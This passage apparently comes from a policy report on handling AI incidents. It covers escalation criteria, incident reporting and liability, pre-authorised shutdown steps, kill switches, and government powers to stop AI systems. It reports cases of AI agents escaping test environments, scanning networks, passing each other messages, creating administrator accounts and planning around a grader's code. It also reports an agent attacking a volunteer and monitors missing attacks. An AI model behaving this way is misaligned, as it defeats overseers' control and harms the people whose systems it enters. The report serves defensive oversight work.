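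7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

They then applied these questions in order to ten incidents, asking which question would trigger an alarm for each incident and on what evidence. "Escalate" meant that countries needed to coordinate a response, "alert" meant that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" meant that no international response was needed.

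| Incident | Result | What decided it, or what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Met the conditions for immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| An exposed database at the agent platform Moltbook | Alert | A near miss with little actual harm |
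| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | Nobody identified the agent's operator or model |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military systems for choosing targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have detected the danger but did not cause it |
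| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | A shared pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |
| A network of over 280 websites fed Russian propaganda into AI training data | Escalate | A shared pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. Gomez and colleagues traced the harder cases to four design patterns, which they also found in existing law.

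SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only after harm is confirmed. A developer usually can't see what a thief does with the weights, so it may never have to report the theft. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement for confirmed harm where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The international rules for smallpox already do without this requirement.

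Assessing each incident alone can understate their combined severity. One fake image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, while millions of them might rate four or five. Under DORA, a bank that suffers at least two smaller incidents within six months with the same apparent root cause must report them as one major incident if together they would count as major. Gomez and colleagues would group AI incidents by technical flaw, model ability or context of use, with a different time window for each.

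Under a rule like DORA's, OpenAI's sighting in May, its June alert and its server failure in July could have counted as a single incident. But someone would first have had to notice their common cause, and that step failed. Under DORA, banks are expected to look for such links once a month. That is far too slow when harms compound quickly, so software would have to compare each new alert with earlier ones as it arrived.

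Some thresholds are impossible to apply in practice. The AI Act counts breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer can't identify such a breach from a log. SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic harm are clear but very high: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both. DORA uses several lower measures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and costs above €100,000. A duty officer could check most of these within an hour.

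The last pattern is looking for a sudden event when the harm is steady. Banks handle steady fraud by expecting a certain level of losses and raising an alarm when losses exceed it. OpenAI could do the same with the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis. A rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean about 70,000 more people a week and could trigger a review. Someone would have to check that the rise did not come from a change in how the company counted.

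Comparing companies is harder. In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000, a share that rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic's category overlaps with what OpenAI measured but isn't the same, so nobody can combine the figures. Gomez and colleagues therefore want companies to agree on categories, then monitor continuously, and only then set the alarm threshold. They also say that triggers in general depend on definitions, and that those definitions depend on data somebody holds.

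### How far to trust a walkthrough

The team that designed the criteria also chose the incidents and decided the results, and it knew how most of the incidents had turned out. This potential bias matters less for finding gaps in a law. If a clause requires an injury and nobody knows of one, the clause won't trigger, no matter who reads it. Ten well-chosen cases are enough to show that such gaps exist.

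The test cases are not enough to show that the eight criteria would work in a real incident outside working hours. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and recommend exercises with people from several organisations. The Grok and psychological harm cases relied heavily on judgement. Neither reached "severe" in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions, but the team classified both as "escalate" after considering the harm as a whole. The test also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce across hundreds of ordinary incidents.

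Discarding the school shooting case is also awkward. The first criterion excludes it, and international coordination would have achieved little. But it was the only case in the set that consisted of a warning failing to reach someone who could act. An organisation that used these criteria for its own alarms would need a separate rule for dangers that its systems detect but do not cause.

The most important limitation for fast incidents is that rapid spread is not by itself a reason to escalate. Gomez and colleagues included the speed of spread in the sixth criterion, but only as relevant to urgency. A small harm that doubled every hour could therefore wait at "moderate" until it became severe, unless it met one of the conditions for immediate escalation. It would be better to score the harm at the size it is likely to reach before help can arrive. An intrusion on four servers that doubles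 every six hours, with help a day away, should count as an intrusion on 64 servers.

### Why people hold back

The rules also have to account for people who keep quiet. Gomez and colleagues see a case for compulsory reporting because AI developers are the first to see most dangers and have the least incentive to report them.

Liability is the most obvious reason. Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other companies need this information to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to prove negligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that AI companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. Fear of lawsuits may explain some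 of these delays, but slow detection explains some too.

Embarrassment and fear of a false alarm can delay warnings lower in the organization, where an engineer must decide whether to wake a manager. Suppose a needless call does the company 1 unit of harm, and silence about a real incident does 99. The engineer should then call whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1%. But the engineer would bear the embarrassment of a needless call, while most of the harm from silence would fall on other people. If the needless call feels ten times as bad as it is, and the harm from silence a tenth as bad, even an honest and diligent engineer will wait until the chance is about 50%.

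A written trigger helps because it removes the choice of whether to call. If the rule requires an engineer to call whenever an agent uses a password it was not given, the engineer does not have to defend the call afterwards. Managers can also help by thanking people for false alarms and by treating a month without any as a cause for concern.

Other industries have tried to reduce the legal risk. International aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame. In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting scheme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The EU's AI Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

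### The November proposal to limit liability

In October the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By its meeting on 12 November, it was discussing how to make reporting safer for companies.

The task force recommended that federal agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It also wanted less duplication between reporting rules and more protection from punishment for operators of critical infrastructure. These recommendations are not binding. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*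 (2026) stresses that Reuters described a discussion, not a new legal protection.

Accounts differ on who would get relief. Newsroom America describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, and Reuters likewise wrote about banks, energy companies and emergency services. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's news post, says that AI companies themselves would be covered. The difference matters a great deal because a power company that reports an intrusion is usually a victim, and punishing it mostly discourages other victims from reporting. A developer whose agents broke into the power company would not be a victim in the same way.

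The case against giving developers the same relief is strong. The prospect of paying for damage is one of their main reasons to prevent it, and a company that expected leniency after reporting might spend less on containment. Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that many experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences when their agents hack others. They disagree about whether to use the existing computer crime law, consumer protection rules or a new statute, and it isn't clear that current law covers such cases. Agencies that promised leniency now would give up claims without knowing what they were worth.

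The proposal might also do little to speed up reporting. Newsroom America describes the relief as depending on good faith and doesn't mention a deadline, so a company could apparently qualify with a report filed months after the incident. Federal agencies can't waive lawsuits by customers or states, so a cautious lawyer might still advise saying nothing.

A narrower protection would keep most of the benefit. The law could stop regulators from using a rescue report as evidence against the company that sent it within, say, 24 hours, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself. Investigators could still establish the same facts from logs. GovAI recommends testing a safe harbour for candid early reports alongside wider compulsory reporting and independent investigations, which would make it harder for a company to report only what suits it. Insurance could add another incentive. Dattani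 (2026) proposes in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier AI companies insure one another through a jointly owned insurer that enforces standards and reviews incidents. Members would then lose money when a competitor hid a problem, so they would have good reason to ask about it.

Someone also has to receive the reports. The task force does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that normally works with infrastructure operators, and experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that this could hamper the task force's work with those operators. The agency did help write the October guidance, so companies can still report to it. A more immediate problem is that the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews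 it. Without that law, a security team wanting to send another company an intruder's address might have to ask its lawyers first.

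## Which actions should be authorised in advance?

Even when a warning reaches the right person, the response can be delayed because that person needs permission to act. In the invented example of a coding agent that found an administrator's password, staff cancelled the passwords six hours after the engineer understood the alert, and five of those hours were spent getting permission.

A company can grant permission in advance, but the permission has to be specific. A rule that "security staff may take emergency measures" leaves an engineer at three in the morning almost as unsure of what they may do as they would be with no rule.

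### What the permission has to say

A usable pre-authorised action has six parts.

| Part | In the coding-agent example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent logs in with a password that nobody issued to it |
| Who may act | The on-call engineer, or a deputy if the engineer doesn't answer within five minutes |
| Scope | Cancel every password the agent has used, and nothing else |
| Duration | The engineer's authority lasts 12 hours |
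| Review | The head of security looks at the decision before the 12 hours are up |
| Undoing it | Staff issue new passwords once the head of security approves |

A good trigger for a pre-authorised action is something a tired person can read off a screen. "The agent is behaving dangerously" is a poor trigger because someone first has to work out whether it is true. Keeping the action narrow limits the damage if it turns out to be a mistake, which also makes managers more willing to authorise it. The plan can also include a wider action, with a stricter trigger, in case cancelling passwords is not enough.

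Time limits matter because emergency measures can continue after the reasons for them have gone, as the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did. When the limit expires, the engineer's authority should end, but the agent should not restart automatically, because the harm could then resume with nobody watching.

Companies also need rules for restarting, as OpenAI's hasty return to testing on 7 July 2026 showed. Whoever approves a restart should have to write down what has changed since the stop.

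American proposals for AI kill switches often leave unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when that would be justified, as Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*. Eran Kahana, a legal researcher at Stanford, told Scientific American that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

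### From rate limits to full withdrawal

The table lists the main actions a developer or host can take, ordered roughly from the least disruptive and easiest to undo to the most disruptive.

| Action | Effect on the harm | Cost if the alarm is false | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows it | Users wait longer | Seconds |
| Pause of an internal evaluation or training run | Stops the agents in that run | Lost research time and idle computers | Hours, from a saved point |
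| Revoked credentials | Closes the routes the agent was using | Some legitimate jobs fail | Hours, while staff issue new ones |
| Loss of tool or network access | Leaves a model that can write text but can't act | Customers lose their automation | Minutes to hours |
| Suspended accounts | Cuts off particular users | Innocent customers lose the service | Minutes, though some customers may leave |
| Rollback to an older model | Removes a flaw that only the new model has | Everyone gets a weaker model, and some products break | Days |
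| Full withdrawal | Stops every use that the developer controls | Everyone who relies on the model loses it | Days or weeks |

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* describes a bill before the US Congress with a shorter series of escalating steps: throttling, suspension and shutdown.

Rate limits are useful because they slow compounding harm and give people time to think, even though they don't stop it. If a limit halves the speed at which agents work, harm that doubled every 20 minutes will double every 40, and over two hours it will grow eightfold instead of 64-fold.

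The order can change with the circumstances. Pausing a training run costs a company a lot of money but barely affects anyone outside it, while revoking one widely shared password might stop a hospital's software from working. Rolling back to an older model doesn't help if that model has the same flaw.

A weak alarm is enough to justify a step near the top of the table, because taking that step needlessly does little harm. A company could let software take the first few steps automatically, let the on-call engineer suspend accounts, and reserve rollback and withdrawal for executives with deputies.

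### What can be shut off at each layer

A developer controls only some of the places where an AI system can be stopped. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels of intervention. Each level has an owner who has technical control, can act narrowly or broadly, and may have no connection with the developer. The table below applies this scheme and adds a column for cases where someone else has a copy of the weights.

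| Layer | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | If somebody else has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's permissions | The customer or service that issued them | Cancel one password | Cancel every password the agent could have seen | Still protects those systems |
| Access to the model | The developer | Block one user | Withdraw the model | Has no effect on the copy |
| Network | The network's operator | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Works if someone knows the addresses |
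| Hardware | The data centre's owner | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre | Works if someone finds the machines and their owner cooperates |

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut off electricity quickly as a last resort.

The right shutdown mechanism depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may take several broader mechanisms at once, so their owners would have to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a shutdown should know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive mechanism that would halt it, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. A company can find most of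 the owners and their telephone numbers before an incident occurs.

Products for limited shutdowns already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local switch is technically trivial but that stopping a system worldwide is almost impossible.

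Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so pre-authorised actions against theft are useful only if they take effect before the copy is complete. If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them out takes about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second, but about 22 hours over one limited to 100 megabits a second. With a permanent limit on outgoing traffic, an engineer who gets an alert at midnight could still cut the connection the next morning, before the copy finishes.

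Some researchers want a hardware switch that would also work on copies. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be made to stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation. According to Axios, the think tank says that versions of the technology exist but need to be made harder to bypass. Such chips could help in the 2030s, but companies writing plans now can't rely on them.

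### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI first published its new rules in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

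OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page safety, security and research staff at any hour, and those staff have the power to end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's technical report adds that the company is building a system to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. The company also promises to specify who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully automatic shutdown for severe issues as OpenAI's eventual goal.

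Under the 30-minute rule, responders would need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June they needed a reason to stop it, and they let it continue after tracing the alert to ExploitGym. That explanation shouldn't be enough under the new rule, because the alert was correct. The agents were scanning the network and leaving each other messages.

OpenAI should state explicitly that an alarm counts as false only if the behaviour did not happen, because people with 30 minutes to clear an alarm will be tempted to accept any plausible explanation. The 30-minute rule also covers only the most severe alerts, and a network scan might not have qualified in June.

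Suppose staff receive 100 severe pages, five of them real, and can clear 80% of the false ones in time. They would then pause 24 runs, 19 of them needlessly. If each needless pause wastes half a day, they lose nine or ten days across all the runs. For an internal test, stopping five real incidents is probably worth that delay.

Together, the two limits allow an hour between when the monitor first flags suspicious activity and the pause. On 8 July, the number of agents exchanging messages doubled about every 45 minutes. At that pace, the harm would grow to about two and a half times its initial size in an hour. If it doubled every ten minutes, it would grow to 64 times its initial size. An hour is much shorter than the days and weeks OpenAI lost in the summer, but it is still too long for the fastest incidents, where software has to act before people do.

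In November OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out a decision to stop a model. *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. A monitor sends the system the task's identifier, and the software that runs the model then rejects the task's next request for output. The 35 seconds come from stored permissions that take time to expire, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects every request until Control Room is working again.

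This deals with part of what went wrong on 20 September, when OpenAI's kill switch failed. If Control Room itself fails, the models now end up stopped. But if a monitor never sends the task's identifier, they would presumably keep running. Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what its agents have already done. In July, for instance, staff also had to remove the administrator accounts that agents had created.

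OpenAI no longer waits for a person to respond to one trigger. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), 日本時事新聞's report on the company's statement of 18 November. This is a sensible place to begin, since such a model should have no internet access and an engineer would have little to weigh up.

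OpenAI restored its own systems cautiously after July. It first paused its frontier models wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then opened a more limited route and checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's later account, its largest paused training run restarted on 28 August after meeting new safety requirements. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to justify running a model even when no alarm had been raised.

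### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published

Anthropic has published more about detecting trouble than about who is authorised to stop it. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, which California's SB 53 requires, covers how it responds to safety incidents. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, hold up a risky action and alert a person, and the classifier it added in 2026 blocks an escape attempt before alerting anyone. For that narrow set of actions, this is faster than paging someone and setting a 30-minute deadline.

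A pre-authorised action triggered by a monitor only works on behaviour the monitor detects. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks to be difficult, so the results don't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. Still, a plan that only the monitor could trigger would never have started for those 20 attacks, so employees and customers need a way to trigger it too.

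Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a different trigger. When a model's test results reach an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which may include pausing deployment or development. This suits a danger that appears over weeks of testing, but it doesn't set out what an engineer should do about an agent that is already somewhere it shouldn't be. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), part of a review of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, found no published framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents, though the company may well have internal procedures.

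OpenAI looked much better in the same review. It told the institute that it had formal incident plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. But it was still slow to act in the summer of 2026, which suggests that published plans are weak evidence of how a company will behave and that the dates of its drills would be better evidence.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Finance has longer experience of software that does harm faster than people can hold a meeting. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it couldn't stop its own order system quickly. In late July its staff had installed new code incorrectly, and this set off an old, defective function. The function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so the system kept sending more.

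In the 45 minutes after the market opened, Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 for customers, according to the US financial markets regulator, the SEC (2013). By the end it held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error in the router, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, which excuses the staff more than the firm.

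Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* recounts that Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. Its risk monitor was not linked to the order system, so exceeding a financial limit did not stop the orders. The SEC also found that Knight lacked adequate written procedures to guide staff through a serious technical incident. The technicians removed the new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which triggered the old function there as well. They should have disconnected the system before trying to repair it.

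The regulator thought Knight should have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The firm sent an average of about 89,000 orders a minute. At that pace, even a generous limit of 1,000 outgoing orders for each customer order would have stopped the router within about two and a half minutes. If the loss also built up evenly, it would have been about $24 million by then.

Knight's losses grew at a steady rate of roughly $10 million a minute, so they weren't strictly compounding, but the incident shows that a stop can be worth having even when harm grows at a steady rate. The regulator's $12 million penalty was tiny compared with the loss itself, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to build a stop, but it apparently hadn't imagined needing one.

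### Market halts in the United States and China

Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall far enough, which gives traders time to find out what is happening. The thresholds are public and apply to everybody.

| | United States, March 2020 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 7% fall in the S&P 500 index: 15-minute halt | 5% move in the CSI 300 index: 15-minute halt |
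| Next threshold | 13% fall: another 15-minute halt | 7% move: market closes for the day |
| Final threshold | 20% fall: market closes for the day | None |
| What happened | Four first-level halts, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March | Market closed early on 4 and 7 January |

The American halts worked reasonably well. Three of the four came within minutes of the opening, and the S&P 500 never reached the second threshold, though on 16 March it closed down 12%, one percentage point short. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the halts the following year and judged that they had worked as intended. The halts gave people time, but on three of the four days the index still ended lower than it had stood at the halt.

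China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On 4 January, its first day in use, trading stopped in the early afternoon after the index fell 5%. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within about seven minutes the index's total loss for the day reached 7% and the market closed. Three days later, the first halt came 12 minutes after the opening, and the index reached the 7% limit within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

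The Chinese regulator acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which prices move faster towards a threshold as they approach it. Anyone who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell until the next day, so traders had reason to sell at once, and their selling brought the closure nearer. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart in a volatile market, compared with six in the United States.

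The breaker was only partly to blame for the falls. China's currency was weakening, a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and shares kept falling through January without any breaker. But the speed of the second fall on both days is hard to explain without the breaker.

A company that sets a trigger for an AI system should consider who might anticipate it. If customers learn that a developer will withdraw a model after three more incidents, some may rush to finish their jobs, adding load at the worst time. Agents may also respond to a trigger. OpenAI found that during the July incident, some of its agents read the published code for ExploitGym and planned around how they believed it would grade them. An agent that had read "pause after ten failed logins" might stop after nine. Companies can publish that a trigger exists and what happens when it fires without publishing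 the threshold. They should also leave a wide gap between the trigger for a pause and the trigger for anything more drastic.

### Mistakes, attackers and hospitals

An attacker can exploit an automatic stop by triggering it deliberately. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have long had this problem, because anyone can lock out a user by entering wrong passwords. Somebody who knew what triggers the stop at a competing AI company could likewise plant evidence of a breach and shut down its service. Control Room carries the same risk because it refuses everything when it fails, although OpenAI uses it for research, where a day's outage mostly hurts OpenAI.

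The usual defence is to require more evidence for larger actions. One signal could be enough to freeze a single agent, while suspending a model for every customer might need two signals from independent systems. The second signal takes time to arrive, which is another reason to take the smaller action first.

Services that other people depend on are the hardest case. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand and recovery took days. A sudden AI shutdown could have similar effects. Even if the developer restored the model within an hour, a hospital could be left with a day of half-finished records.

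*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) urges organisations to plan for losing their AI suppliers, and TechTarget advises them to cover shutdowns in their contracts. Developers can help by keeping a short list of critical customers, agreeing a fallback with each, and phoning them before a broad shutdown. These customers should be exempt from the withdrawal of a whole model but not from the freezing of a particular agent, because a hospital is a bad place to leave a compromised agent running.

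Stopping a system quickly can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, it wiped the agents' messages from the working system. Investigators could still read the messages later because staff had preserved the old server's storage, but anyone who looked at the new server on 7 July would have seen nothing odd. A plan should make copying the logs the first automatic step, since software can do it in the background. Freezing an agent is better than deleting it because freezing preserves evidence. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model responsible instead of destroying them.

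Some people have the power to shut a system down and don't use it. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even a simple one, because a shutdown is costly and competitors keep operating. The engineer on call has the same reasons to hesitate before shutting a system down as before waking a manager.

Toyota found a good answer decades ago. A worker who sees a fault on the assembly line pulls a cord, which calls a team leader, and the line stops at the end of the current work cycle unless the leader clears the problem first. The worker only has to report a doubt, and the stop happens by default. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same structure. It would be stronger if reviewers checked only whether the trigger had been met, regardless of whether the alarm was correct.

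### Rehearsing

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency in the roles they would have in a real one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security on 13 June 2024, at a Microsoft site in Virginia. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours working out how they would share information and coordinate a response to a simulated attack involving an AI system. A second exercise that September, in San Francisco, used a financial-sector scenario. About 150 people took part in the two exercises.

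The main result was a playbook, published in January 2025, with checklists of what companies should tell the agency about an AI incident and how the agency would pass that information on. The playbook is useful for the escalation stage, but the published results cover information sharing, not decision times. Both exercises also predate agents as capable as those of 2026.

A discussion also can't reveal that a switch is broken. In early September 2026, everybody in such a discussion would have said that OpenAI's system would shut down a run that reached the internet. Stopping a harmless run for practice might have shown that it wouldn't. Companies need to hold both discussions and live drills, and to time them. They could page the real on-call engineer on a Sunday without notice, check whether the deputy's telephone number still works, and record how many minutes pass before the test agent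 stops.

### A one-page plan for a spreading agent

Suppose a company's coding agent runs inside its customers' systems. One version has started using passwords it finds on one server to enter others, and the number of servers it has entered doubles every 20 minutes. The plan is triggered if, within an hour, agents at two or more customers use credentials that nobody issued to them. The last column gives the number of servers entered if none of the earlier steps has worked.

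| Minute | Who acts | Action | Servers entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring software | Copies the logs to separate storage, freezes the agent at the affected customers, slows the same version everywhere else, and pages the on-call engineer and a deputy | 4 |
| 5 | The engineer, or the software if nobody has answered | Cancels every credential the agent has used and cuts its network access at those customers | 5 |
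| 10 | The engineer | Sends those customers three lines on what happened, what to search for and whom to call; tells critical customers to prepare their fallback | 6 |
| 15 | The deputy | Checks the customers' own login records to see whether the agent has stopped | 7 |
| 30 | The head of security, or a deputy | Removes tool access from that version for all customers, unless the engineer has shown that the logins did not happen | 11 |
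| 45 | The duty manager | Warns cloud companies, other developers and the regulator's duty officer | 19 |
| 60 | The chief executive, or a deputy | Decides whether to roll back or withdraw the model | 32 |

The engineer's authority ends after four hours, by which time the head of security must have reviewed every step. The agent stays frozen until somebody approves its return, which nobody may do until two hours have passed without a new unauthorised login. Two hours is six doubling times, so one compromised server that everyone had missed would have become 64, and somebody would probably have noticed. Service then returns to a few customers at a time, starting with those whose systems hold the fewest passwords.

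If the company had waited three hours to hold a meeting before acting, the agent could have entered about 2,000 servers, if there were that many to enter. The times in the plan suit a harm that doubles every 20 minutes and would be needlessly short for one that doubles every day. A company should set its own times based on how much growth it can tolerate before each step.

The check at minute 15 is the easiest step to skip, because by then the engineer's screen shows that the agent is frozen. The check uses the customers' records because they don't depend on the company's own software being right. On 20 September, a check like this could have shown OpenAI within minutes that its run was still going.

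## Could a government stop an AI system quickly?

A government can stop an AI system within hours if a company controls the system and obeys the order. The US government showed this in June 2026, when it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. If whoever controls the system can't or won't act, officials need help from a court, a data centre or an electricity company, and getting it may take days.

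### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. The order was an export control, a kind of rule that normally governs which goods and technology may leave the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

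Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the US order, and both models were off by the next day. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says AI companies should now consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

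The letter didn't explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic found that other public models could spot them without a jailbreak. This account comes from the company with the most to lose, and officials may have known more. But even if they were right to worry, a company that doesn't know what the danger is can't fix it, and has little choice but to switch everything off.

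The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The restriction therefore lasted 18 days, and customers waited slightly longer for access.

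Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Some of these users would have been security staff, who use such models to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's other models kept working, which must have limited the damage. The company gave no figure for the damage in its statement.

The order took hours to carry out after the letter arrived, and 18 days to undo. The hours exclude whatever time officials spent learning about the jailbreak and deciding what to do.

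### What governments can order today

Few of the powers a government could use now were written for AI incidents. The times below are estimates unless the table lists a precedent.

| Authority | Power | What it reaches | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Export control order | Use by foreigners, and in practice possibly everyone | Hours, as in June 2026 |
| US federal courts | Temporary restraining order, at the government's request | Companies and property within the court's authority | About a day, if the evidence is ready |
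| California | Fines under SB 53, or a request to a court | Frontier developers | No quick route of its own |
| European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Probably weeks |
| National data protection authorities in the EU | Ban on processing personal data | A service in one country | About a day, as in Italy in 2023 |
| UK ministers | Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Almost anything in the UK | Perhaps a day |
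| Chinese authorities | Suspension of a service, or limits on a network | Services and networks in China | Probably hours |

The Commerce Department can move fast partly because the 2018 export control law exempts most of its decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. But the power is poorly suited to AI incidents because they may not involve any foreigners. For example, an American company's agent could break into American hospitals from an American data centre. The June order stopped a whole model only because Anthropic went further than the order required.

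American courts can also be quick. In 2011 the Justice Department asked a federal court in Connecticut for help against Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had hijacked. The court issued a temporary restraining order that let officials replace the criminals' control servers and tell infected machines in the United States to stop running the malware. A judge can grant such an order without hearing the other side, but it then normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. Preparing the evidence usually takes longer than the hearing, and an AI case might be harder to explain to a judge than one about stolen bank passwords.

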